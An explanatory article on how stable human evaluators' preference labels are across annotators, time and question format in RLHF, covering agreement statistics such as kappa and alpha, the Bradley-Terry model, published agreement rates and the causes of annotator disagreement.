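# Stability of human evaluators' preferences across time, annotators and context

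## What does it mean for an evaluator's preference to be stable?

Developers of language models rely on people to judge which of two outputs is better. In this task, called a pairwise comparison, an evaluator (also called an annotator, labeler, rater or crowdworker) reads a prompt and two candidate answers and picks one. The recorded choice is a preference label. Evaluators' preferences are stable to the extent that these labels would stay the same if someone else did the judging, if the same person did it again, or if the question came in a different form.

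Developers use preference labels mainly for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons and use them to train a reward model, which gives each output a score meant to match the evaluators' choices. Finally, they score the language model's answers with the reward model and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. RLHF is now one stage of a longer process. Another stage rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. RLHF mostly handles style and other preferences that are hard to quantify, so there is usually no answer key to check a label against.

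Evaluators can judge very quickly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, each a second or two long, and the contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. Comparing chatbot replies requires more reading. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a model and choose the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. The researchers largely let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant, so two people with different ideas of helpfulness could give opposite labels and both be doing the job properly.

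A reward model learns from many thousands of labels, so it can tolerate a fair amount of inconsistency. Inconsistency is a bigger problem for plans that use AI to help people evaluate. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modeling for tasks too hard for a person to judge alone. The user trains a first agent on simpler tasks, and that agent then helps the user evaluate a more capable one, which can help with the next. If the task is to write a fantasy novel, the assisting agent might summarize the plot, check the grammar and follow how the characters develop, so that the user can judge the book without reading all of it.

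Leike and colleagues' first assumption is that "We can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy," which presupposes that those intentions are steady enough to learn. They also leave open whether small mistakes by one agent grow into larger ones in the next. They are concerned there with the agents' errors, but the user gives feedback at every level, so the user's inconsistency enters at every level too.

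Suppose an evaluator prefers answer A, reads a model's critique of A, and switches to B. The critique may have pointed out a real flaw, or it may have led the evaluator to abandon a sound judgment. It may also have had no effect, because the evaluator might reverse, say, one in five preferences anyway when shown the same pair again. The switch is very hard to interpret until someone has measured that reversal rate.

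### Three questions about stability

Researchers may call preferences stable when different people give the same label to the same item (inter-annotator agreement), when one person gives the same label on seeing the item again (self-agreement), or when the answer stays the same after a change of wording or format. Stability in one sense guarantees little about the others. A panel can split 60 to 40 on a pair of answers even if every member would repeat their own choice a month later, and a perfectly repeatable evaluator might still choose differently if asked for a rating out of ten.

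Klaus Krippendorff, who studied how trained readers code newspapers and other texts, drew up the standard vocabulary. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, he distinguishes stability (a coder repeats their own earlier coding), replicability, which he elsewhere calls reproducibility (independent coders with the same instructions produce the same coding), and accuracy (the coding matches a trusted standard). He ranks evidence of reproducibility above evidence of stability because a test with several coders detects each coder's inconsistency as well as the differences between them. Evidence of accuracy would be stronger still, but trusted standards rarely exist. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, applies the scheme to language annotation and notes that low self-agreement damages both reproducibility and accuracy.

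The ranking fits preferences less well than it fits newspaper coding. When two coders disagree about whether an article mentions a candidate, one of them has probably made a mistake, whereas two evaluators might disagree about which apology sounds warmer without either being wrong. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) introduced the term "human label variation" for this kind of disagreement, which may reflect subjectivity or several plausible answers, and argued that developers should keep the information. Low reproducibility can therefore reflect real differences between evaluators. Low stability is harder to explain this way, because it means the same person gave different answers at different times. That person may have formed the preference on the spot or may have had no opinion to begin with. Krippendorff's test of reproducibility keeps the instructions fixed, so a dataset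 could pass it even if the preferences depend on the question's wording or format.

Noise, shift and drift are different kinds of change over time. A commuter might buy coffee from the same stand every morning, choosing the dark roast four days out of five and the light roast on the other, for no lasting reason. This day-to-day variation is noise. If the commuter comes home from a week in Naples unable to stand the light roast and never orders it again, that is a shift, a lasting change in the underlying preference. Drift is a gradual change in the recorded choices, such as the dark roast going from 60% to 80% of the commuter's orders over a year. The term describes only the record, because the commuter's taste may have changed or the stand may have started burning the light roast.

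One reversed label cannot show whether an evaluator's preference has changed. Drift across a whole labeling project is even harder to interpret, because the labels can shift without any evaluator changing their mind. Bai and colleagues warn that their pool of crowdworkers changed during the project, and in the last phase the team also replaced the models being compared roughly every week.

### Measuring agreement

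The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two sets of labels match. The two sets can come from two people, or from one person on two occasions. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, call it "flawed in nearly all important respects". Their strongest objection is that the bottom of the scale has no useful meaning. Two people who choose between each pair of answers by flipping a coin will match about half the time, so 50% agreement can occur without any shared judgment.

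Cohen's kappa corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the usual definition:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which the two evaluators would match if each kept their own overall mix of labels but assigned them without looking at the items. Say two evaluators agree on 73% of comparisons and each picks the left-hand answer half the time. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46, a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Bai and colleagues found 63% average agreement between their crowdworkers and Anthropic's own researchers, which they called poor. If chance agreement were also 0.50 there, kappa would be 0.26.

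The same 73% agreement is further above chance when there are more options. If the form offers four equally popular answers, such as "A is much better", "A is slightly better" and the two equivalents for B, two people answering at random will match only a quarter of the time, and kappa is (0.73 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.64. An older statistic, Bennett's S, calculates chance agreement from the number of options alone and gives the same 0.46 and 0.64. Hayes and Krippendorff point out that S counts options even if nobody uses them, so if evaluators press only two of the four buttons, it underestimates chance agreement and the score is too high.

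Lopsided labels have the opposite effect. If both evaluators pick the left-hand answer 80% of the time, they will match by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of items, so 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.16.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through an example in which two observers label ten items 0 or 1 and match on six of them, a disagreement rate of 40%. Fourteen of their twenty labels are 0s and six are 1s, so two labels drawn at random from the pool would differ 44.2% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.40/0.442, or 0.095, barely above the 0 that indicates chance-level agreement.

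Kappa on the same ten items is 0.091. James describes kappa and alpha as equivalent for two annotators with no missing labels. This is only approximately true, because kappa calculates chance agreement from each person's own mix of labels, while alpha pools the labels, which Hayes and Krippendorff prefer. Under kappa, two evaluators who favor different options get a lower chance baseline, so a systematic disagreement between them can raise the score. Alpha also works with any number of evaluators, with missing labels, and with scales on which small disagreements should count less than large ones. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) used alpha on a dataset with incomplete labels to test whether a language model could replace one member of a human panel without changing the panel's agreement.

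Researchers conventionally describe ranges of kappa and alpha with words such as "fair", "moderate" and "substantial", though James notes that there is no general agreement on the cut-offs. Hayes and Krippendorff think the right test is whether the remaining unreliability is tolerable for the data's intended use, not whether agreement beats chance. Noise that averages out over 100,000 training labels could ruin an attempt to find out whether one critique changed one person's mind.

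### What the Bradley-Terry model already predicts

Developers have built a certain amount of inconsistency into RLHF from the start. To get from choices to scores, reward models generally use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes it as the common way to model preference data. Every output has a score. The chance that an evaluator picks A over B depends only on the difference d between A's score and B's:

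P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

This is the logistic function. It gives 50% when the scores are equal and approaches 100% as A's lead grows. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. Christiano and colleagues, who used the formula to train agents from human comparisons, liken it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. Training then searches for the scores that make the evaluators' recorded choices most probable.

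The formula can also describe one person who judges the same pair twice and has forgotten the first answer by the second sitting. If p is the chance of picking A, the two answers match with probability p² + (1 − p)², shown in the third column below. The last column adds a correction from Christiano and colleagues, who assumed a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random because people make mistakes at some constant rate even when the better option is obvious.

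| Score difference | Chance of picking the higher-scoring output | Expected self-agreement | Expected self-agreement with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% | 52% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 59% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% | 73% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% | 83% |
| 5 | 99% | 99% | 89% |

An evaluator whose preferences never change should still reverse about four answers in ten on pairs one point apart. With the correction for random answers, self-agreement never gets much above 90%, even on the easiest pairs. A self-agreement figure therefore means little unless one knows how close the pairs were.

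There is some evidence that the curve fits. Bai and colleagues compared their reward models' score differences with crowdworkers' choices on held-out pairs, and the logistic curve fit very well for models trained only on helpfulness data. They also found that the reward models predicted choices less well when both replies scored highly, partly because such replies tend to have similar scores. If so, labels should become less repeatable as language models improve, even if the labelers themselves don't change.

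The formula can even produce circular answers, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. When three outputs have equal scores, a quarter of all sets of three forced choices will be circular by chance. Amidei proposes using such circles to check consistency without asking anyone the same question twice, but accepts that the check does not suit forced choices, because an evaluator answering at random would pass it 75% of the time. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out that a single score per output cannot represent the preferences of someone whose answers are reliably circular, rather than circular by chance.

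The basic formula also doesn't account for who is answering, or when. Suppose 88% of the labels on some pair favor A, which corresponds to a score difference of 2. Every evaluator could be picking A 88% of the time, or 88% of evaluators could always pick A while the other 12% always pick B. In both cases, the reward model learns the same scores and two different evaluators agree 79% of the time. But evaluators who are asked again would repeat their own answer only 79% of the time in the first case, and every time in the second. Telling the two cases apart therefore requires asking the same people the same question more than once.

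## How often do different evaluators prefer the same output?

Developers have mostly measured agreement between people rather than one person's consistency, because it is easier to ask two people the same question than to ask one person twice. Two people choosing between the same two outputs usually pick the same winner 60% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This rate has changed little since 2020, but it depends heavily on which pairs people see and whether they can call a tie.

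### The founding figures

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a language model at OpenAI on people's choices among four outputs and measured agreement on two tasks. In the sentiment task, people read a book passage with four machine-written continuations and picked the most positive and happy one. In the summarization task, they read a Reddit post from the TL;DR dataset with four summaries and picked the best. Freelancers working through the labeling company Scale AI judged the outputs, with 5% of the questions going to five different labelers each. Two of the paper's authors later answered a sample of those questions.

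Two labelers made the same choice 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. Two authors did so 62% and 61% of the time, and random answers would match 25% of the time. These numbers come from the paper's appendix. The main text reports the 38% and 46% as agreement between an author and a labeler, which the appendix lists as 44% and 38%. The appendix is more likely to be right, since it lists all three kinds of pair separately.

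The rate at which Ziegler and colleagues agreed with each other is more worrying. They had written the instructions and were trying to do the job properly, but they still disagreed on almost four questions in ten. They attributed this to the task, because when all four summaries are flawed, the evaluator has to weigh one kind of flaw against another, which is hard to do consistently.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, again used Reddit posts but changed nearly everything else. Labelers compared two summaries at a time. They first went through paid training, in which they were sometimes shown which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept only the labelers who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. Before reading a post, labelers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities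 they might have missed after reading the post. They then recorded their preference, and how confident they were in it, on a nine-point scale. They could also ask questions in a shared chat room or during office hours.

To calculate agreement, the researchers ignored how confident each person was and left out comparisons on which either person was indifferent. Labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time in the training data and 73% in the main evaluation. Researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (with a standard error of four points), and labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time on the same kind of comparison (with a standard error of two points). These errors are too large to conclude that labelers agreed with researchers more often than researchers agreed with each other.

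OpenAI then built InstructGPT, a set of models trained to follow all kinds of instructions. Its labelers ranked four to nine outputs per prompt. Those who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who produced none of it agreed 77.3% of the time. Only the training labelers had passed a screening test, so screening evidently didn't produce the agreement. Bai and colleagues chose their crowdworkers for the quality of their writing and never filtered them by agreement. These crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers 63% of the time.

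The table corrects these figures for chance using the kappa formula. The correction assumes that evaluators choose every position on the form equally often, so chance agreement is 25% for four-way choices and 50% for two-way choices. For InstructGPT, it also assumes that the published rates measure agreement on pairs of outputs within a ranking.

| Project | Evaluators compared | Task | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
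|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Two labelers | Happiest of four continuations | 38% | 0.17 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Two labelers | Best of four summaries | 46% | 0.28 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Two authors | Happiest of four continuations | 62% | 0.49 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Two authors | Best of four summaries | 61% | 0.48 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two labelers | Better of two summaries | 72–73% | 0.44–0.46 |
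| Stiennon and colleagues | Two researchers | Better of two summaries | 73% | 0.46 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labeler and researcher | Better of two summaries | 73–77% | 0.46–0.54 |
| InstructGPT | Two training labelers | Ranking four to nine outputs | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT | Two held-out labelers | Ranking four to nine outputs | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Bai and colleagues | Researcher and crowdworker | Better of two chatbot replies | 63% | 0.26 |

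Agreement among the researchers who designed these tasks was 61% in 2019 and 73% in 2020, but the second team had fewer options to choose from. After accounting for that difference, agreement was about the same in both years.

After correcting for chance, the improvement among labelers on summaries is smaller but still present, from 0.28 to at least 0.44. Some of the remaining improvement could still come from the format, because the correction doesn't make best-of-four and best-of-two choices fully comparable. Ziegler and colleagues extended the Bradley-Terry formula to four options by making each output's chance of winning proportional to e raised to its score. If four summaries have scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, two evaluators who follow this formula will choose the same best-of-four 48% of the time and agree 72% of the time on the six possible pairs. Corrected for chance, these figures are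 0.31 and 0.44. In this example, changing only the format produces nearly the whole gap between the two sets of labelers.

But a change of format should have helped the researchers too, and their score did not rise. The training and selection of labelers is therefore a more likely explanation, although the researchers' margins of error are wide and the two teams judged different summaries.

After the correction, Bai and colleagues' figure also remains lower, with their 0.26 well below the 0.46 to 0.54 that Stiennon and colleagues measured between labelers and researchers in much the same format. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had trained its labelers to judge as the researchers did, so high agreement in the OpenAI studies partly reflects how well that training worked.

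### Easy pairs and hard pairs

Agreement may depend as much on the pair being compared as on the people comparing it. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time when comparing a summary from an early version of the model with one written by a person. They agreed only about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same fully trained model, run at a setting that makes its output more random. Corrected for chance, those figures are 0.60 and 0.30. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, they correspond to score differences of about two points and a little over one.

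That range is about as wide as the gap between InstructGPT's held-out labelers and Anthropic's crowdworkers. A team could therefore raise its agreement rate considerably by comparing a good model with a bad one, without changing or retraining its evaluators. Part of the difference between Anthropic's 63% and OpenAI's 73% might also come from Anthropic's pairs being harder to judge, but readers can't work out how much from the published figures.

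Labelers' agreement with researchers depended on the labelers' skill as well as the difficulty of the comparison. The least proficient labelers agreed with researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, while the most proficient agreed about 85% of the time on the easiest. In OpenAI's later project on summarizing whole books, two labelers who had each read the entire book agreed nearly 80% of the time about which model-written summary was better. Labelers on that project agreed less when the text they worked from was less coherent.

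*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar spread with much better models. To provide a human baseline for SAGE, a test of how consistently language models judge answers, twenty graduate students judged answers to 50 questions. Each question had six answers, making 15 pairs, and each pair appeared twice, in opposite orders. The six answers came from six models ranging from weak to strong in the easy set, and from one capable model in the hard set.

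The two verdicts on a pair matched 85.5% of the time in the easy set and 66.8% of the time in the hard set, not far from the 80% and 65% of 2020. The students were not rushing. In a timing study on the same material, graduate-level evaluators averaged 7.3 minutes on an easy comparison and 10.4 minutes on a hard one, while Christiano and colleagues' contractors had needed a few seconds for a video clip.

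Feng and colleagues' measure, "intra-pair instability", captures different things for language models and people. The same model sees both orders of a pair, so its score reflects its consistency with itself. The researchers gave the two orders to different students to stop them from remembering their first answer, which means the human score combines disagreement between people with any effect of the order. So the lower score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard set (0.250, against the students' 0.332) doesn't show that it is a steadier judge than a student.

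### What does discussion do?

Researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' study agreed on 95% of the comparisons they had discussed with each other, the highest agreement rate in the study. Stiennon and colleagues don't say how many comparisons the researchers discussed or how they chose them.

Discussion could produce 95% agreement by revealing mistakes or by encouraging conformity. In the first case, one researcher might point out that a summary says the boyfriend moved out when it was the girlfriend, which the other had missed. Most ordinary disagreement would then come from carelessness, and 95% would be closer to how often people would agree if they always read closely. In the second case, the less confident or more junior researcher gives way and keeps their opinion to themselves.

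The two researchers may instead have settled on a rule, such as preferring an accurate summary with gaps to a fuller one with a small error. The instructions to labelers left room for this because they listed the qualities of a good summary in rough order of importance, with a note that there were no firm rules for trading them off. A different team might have discussed the question just as sensibly and settled on the opposite rule.

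Researchers could test these explanations by having two pairs of people discuss the same comparisons, with no contact between the pairs. If discussion mainly corrects errors, both pairs should choose the same winners. If it mainly produces conformity or local rules, the members of each pair will agree with each other, but the two pairs will often differ. A local rule should also carry over to new comparisons that the members of a pair judge separately, whereas simple deference should not. Until someone runs this experiment, the 95% figure is not evidence of reproducibility in Krippendorff's sense, which requires coders to work independently.

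This suggests that few of the disagreements were firm. If the comparisons they discussed were typical, discussion would have reduced the researchers' disagreements from 27 in every 100 comparisons to five. People whom a colleague can persuade this easily might be just as easily persuaded by a model's critique, whether or not the critique is right.

### Ties and scales

Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons on which someone was indifferent. Bai and colleagues kept only comparisons in which the crowdworker expressed more than the weakest available preference. Excluding comparisons in these ways can change the agreement rate more than a year of training labelers does.

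In an invented example, two evaluators judge 100 pairs of outputs on a form that allows ties. They choose the same winner on 50 pairs and opposite winners on 8. Both call a tie on 10, and on the other 32 one calls a tie and the other picks a winner. Each evaluator calls a tie on 26% of the pairs and splits the rest evenly between left and right. A researcher could report their agreement in any of the following ways.

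| Treatment of ties | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| A tie is a third answer, and only exact matches count | 60% | 0.39 |
| A tie against a choice counts as half a match | 76% | 0.49 |
| A tie against a choice counts as three-quarters of a match | 84% | 0.57 |
| The researcher drops every pair on which anyone called a tie | 86% | 0.72 |
| The form has no tie button, and people who would have used it flip a coin | 71% | 0.42 |

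The figure in the bottom row is almost exactly the familiar 72%. Feng and colleagues cite the rates from two evaluation projects, 66% for AlpacaFarm and 63% for MT-Bench, as examples of low agreement. Comparing those rates with 72% requires knowing how each project handled ties.

Human evaluators often judge two outputs equally good. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people compared conversations in which two versions of an AI system had answered the same question, and they marked 39 of 96 comparisons "equally good". Dropping these ties would remove about two-fifths of the data, and they are probably the comparisons on which people would have disagreed most.

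For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026), six colleagues volunteered to judge 120 pairs of answers written by six models, with ties allowed. The researchers excluded one volunteer who agreed with the others less than they agreed with each other. Agreement among the remaining five had an alpha of 0.47. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other chose an answer. When both chose an answer, kappa averaged 0.68.

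That 0.68 probably doesn't reflect much better agreement than studies from 2019 to 2022 found. For alpha, Casu and colleagues recorded each verdict as the winning model's name or a tie. With six models, that makes seven possible labels, so the formula puts chance agreement at only about 15%, even though each comparison involves only two models. An alpha of 0.47 then means that two volunteers gave the same verdict about 55% of the time. Combined with the 63% and the volunteers' 23% tie rate, this implies that when both picked a side, they picked the same one a little under three-quarters of the time. That rate fits a kappa of 0.68 only if the researchers used model names for kappa too. If the verdicts are treated as a choice between two options, kappa is just under 0.5, about the same as for Stiennon and colleagues' labelers six years earlier.

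Ties reduce agreement less when the instructions define them. For *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators used four set criteria to sort 100 pairs into four categories, two of which were kinds of tie. All three gave the same label on 70 pairs, and kappa between any two annotators was 0.67 to 0.77. Agreement was high whether the researchers merged the two kinds of tie or kept them separate. The researchers concluded that the task could be decided objectively and was not a matter of taste. This is a good reason not to expect similar agreement when annotators judge which reply is more helpful.

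The same votes can also produce different agreement scores depending on the statistic used. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters each judged 400 pairs of dialogues about dementia care. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.52. It treats the three possible answers (either dialogue or a tie) as unrelated categories. An ordinal version of Krippendorff's alpha, which counts a tie against a choice as a smaller disagreement than two opposite choices, was 0.59.

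### Larger datasets of chatbot preferences

Most of these studies are small, but in *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) re-examined the individual labels behind two large datasets of chatbot answers, with prompts mainly from real users. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs and could call one answer significantly better or slightly better, or declare a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators separately scored each answer in about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5. The researchers inferred preferences from the difference between the two answers' scores, counting one point as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

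Quadratic weighted kappa measures agreement between annotators and penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size. If one annotator finds A significantly better and another finds B significantly better, their answers are four steps apart, and the disagreement counts sixteen times as much as one between answers one step apart. Agreement by this measure was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

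These scores are low, but the difference between them is little evidence of whether comparing answers works better than rating them separately. The two projects used different prompts, answers and annotators, and which dataset shows more disagreement depends on the measure. Zhang and colleagues called a pair "diverging" if its annotators disagreed about the winner, excluding cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. By that definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. But strong disagreement, where each answer had at least one annotator who found it significantly better, was more common in HelpSteer2 (15% of pairs) than in MultiPref (11%).

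A single dissenter among four or five annotators can make a pair of outputs count as diverging, so neither percentage is the rate at which two people disagree. The original public release of HelpSteer2 also left out the samples with the most disagreement, so agreement calculated from that version would be too high. Zhang and colleagues restored those samples, and they attribute most of the disagreement to vague prompts and differences in taste rather than to annotators' mistakes.

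### Persuasion and emotional support

Agreement can fall almost to chance on some questions. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed 56% of the time, with an alpha of 0.118. Evaluators who follow a Bradley-Terry model would agree that often on pairs whose scores are about two-thirds of a point apart. The same result could also come from people who each know very well what persuades them but are persuaded by different things.

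Asking evaluators about something more specific than preference doesn't necessarily make them agree more. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, showed 94 American adults posts from people in distress, each with three replies from a language model. The participants rated how far each reply soothed the writer, offered another way of seeing the situation, and endorsed the writer's account of who was to blame. The intraclass correlation, a measure of reliability (roughly the share of the variation in individual ratings that comes from differences between the replies rather than from the raters), was 0.29 for soothing, 0.27 for reframing and 0.08 for endorsement.

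Two clinically trained annotators agreed much more closely on 60 of the replies, with weighted kappas of 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40. Some of that advantage may come from the sample, because Chi and colleagues chose replies with both high and low levels of endorsement, and agreement statistics tend to rise when items differ more. The kappa of 0.40, for endorsement, is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64.

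The untrained participants also rated how helpful each reply was. The model had written one reply as a friend, one as a therapist and one with no assigned role. Average ratings were nearly identical, between 2.73 and 2.87 out of 4, even though the friend replies endorsed the writer's account more than the therapist replies did. If a developer had asked for pairwise comparisons of these replies, many pairs could well have been close calls, where evaluators agree least. The labels would then have carried little information about differences in endorsement, which the clinically trained annotators could at least partly detect. The trained annotators' higher agreement is ambiguous in the same way as the researchers' 95%, though, because they may have learned in training to notice more or just to apply the same convention.

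## Why do evaluators disagree?

Two evaluators can prefer different answers because they understood the request differently, because one of them likes bullet points, or because one of them had stopped reading. Zhang and colleagues tried to estimate how common each cause is by reading the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They developed a list of ten causes from 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then labeled 50 new pairs from each dataset with those causes, allowing more than one per pair. They agreed only partly, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when a match required exactly the same set of causes.

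| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One reply complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

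Each column adds to about 160% because many pairs had several causes. The samples were small, so any of these figures could easily be ten points off. Zhang and colleagues conclude that over 75% of the disagreements come from "individual predilections" rather than annotators' errors.

### From vague requests to plain mistakes

One HelpSteer2 user typed "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a database program). One reply described in the first person what such a server is like, while the other imitated the server's command prompt and then asked what to do next. The user might have wanted either, and annotators have to guess because they can't ask.

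Other requests are clear, but people like different answers. A MultiPref user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift and got one reply of 356 words and another of 53. Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Earlier studies found that annotators favor longer replies on average, but many of them could still reliably prefer shorter ones.

Disagreements over values mostly involve refusals. When a user asked about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one reply rejected the idea and the other began a list of methods. Such disagreements were common in MultiPref and rare in HelpSteer2, probably because MultiPref includes prompts that Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote to provoke harmful answers. How often each cause of disagreement appears therefore depends heavily on which prompts a dataset includes.

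Evaluators can also interpret the same criterion differently. Bai and colleagues let their crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant, hoping that data from a varied crowd would be as valuable as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example in which a user feels tired and can't concentrate. Two annotators could honestly disagree about which reply is more helpful. One who cares most about calming the user might pick a reply that promises they are healthy and recommends sleep, while one who cares most about getting the user to a doctor might pick a reply that mentions a possible brain tumor.

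Evaluators can still disagree when they have detailed instructions. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 360 model replies to invented mental-health messages. The psychiatrists shared a written rubric and practiced with it together for 90 minutes. On one item, they rated how clearly a reply marked the limits of what an AI can do. One psychiatrist gave high marks only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Their average scores were 2.1 and 3.8 out of 5, respectively, and the intraclass correlation among all three psychiatrists was 0.087.

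Jafari and colleagues also point out that the strict psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that the lenient one gave a 4. But the strict psychiatrist gave a 2 almost as often overall, to 92% of all the replies, so the two may not have been ranking the replies in opposite orders. They used different thresholds for their scores, for reasons that both could explain in interviews.

Evaluators also disagree because some of them make mistakes. For *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) recruited 106 people to rate pairs of replies. In an initial check where one reply was obvious nonsense, 12 people preferred the nonsense. Other mistakes come from not knowing the subject. A HelpSteer2 user asked for an algorithm to find a generator of a certain mathematical group, and one reply recommended the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. An annotator who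 didn't know what the sieve does could easily have preferred that reply.

Buyl and colleagues estimated how often annotators choose against every relevant principle. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o compare pairs of replies on 21 principles, then looked at the pairs where at least one principle favored one reply and none favored the other. Human annotators chose the reply that no principle favored on 28.9% of these pairs in Anthropic's harmlessness data, and on 14.4% in a second safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. They call these choices arbitrary. Some probably are, but GPT-4o may have misjudged some pairs, and annotators may have had good reasons that weren't among the 21 principles.

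### Firm tastes and coin flips

The taxonomy of Zhang and colleagues has no category for an annotator who misclicked or guessed. Its "errors" category covers mistakes in the replies, which annotators may miss or weigh differently. The researchers also inferred every cause from the finished pair of replies. If an annotator had chosen at random between the necklace replies, a reader would still see a difference of 300 words and attribute the disagreement to length. The 75% is therefore better read as the share of disagreements that have a plausible explanation, which may not be what caused them.

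The amount of disagreement also isn't enough to establish that evaluators have different tastes. Suppose four interchangeable evaluators each independently pick the better answer 88% of the time and never call a tie. They will fail to agree unanimously on 40% of pairs, close to the 39% of pairs on which MultiPref's evaluators diverge. MultiPref allows ties and slight preferences, which complicates the calculation, but random variation could produce a figure of this size without any differences in taste.

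*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, classifies disagreements by their source (the data, the task or the annotator) and, separately, by whether they are systematic or random. A single agreement score doesn't reveal either. In the invented example below, four evaluators judge the same four pairs twice. Nora and Omar both care about accuracy, so they agree on pairs 1 and 2, where one answer is more accurate. Pairs 3 and 4 differ only in length, and Nora always prefers the shorter answer while Omar always prefers the longer one. Pia and Quinn are guessing.

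| Evaluator | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Self-agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | A, then A | B, then B | A, then A | B, then B | 100% |
| Omar | A, then A | B, then B | B, then B | A, then A | 100% |
| Pia | A, then B | B, then B | B, then A | A, then A | 50% |
| Quinn | A, then B | A, then A | B, then B | B, then A | 50% |

Nora and Omar agree with each other on two pairs out of four, both times. So do Pia and Quinn. Correcting for chance doesn't help, because kappa is zero for both couples. Only the repeated answers tell them apart. (A real test would need many more pairs, since a guesser will repeat all four answers by luck one time in sixteen.)

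Self-agreement can't identify every cause of disagreement. Someone who misread the instructions, or who always picks the longer answer to save time, will be just as consistent as Nora. To catch these cases, researchers have to ask annotators for their reasons. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues had annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another and explain each label. In a second round, the annotators judged whether each explanation supported its label. The study counts labels without a valid explanation as errors and treats the rest as legitimate variation, even when they conflict.

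### Error to remove or information to keep?

Developers have traditionally treated disagreement as label error and tried to reduce it by training labelers, clarifying guidelines and removing poor labelers. This makes sense where only one label can be correct, since disagreement can then be a sign of mistakes, as *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023) notes. There is some evidence that this approach works for preferences too, since agreement on summaries rose after OpenAI began to train and select its labelers.

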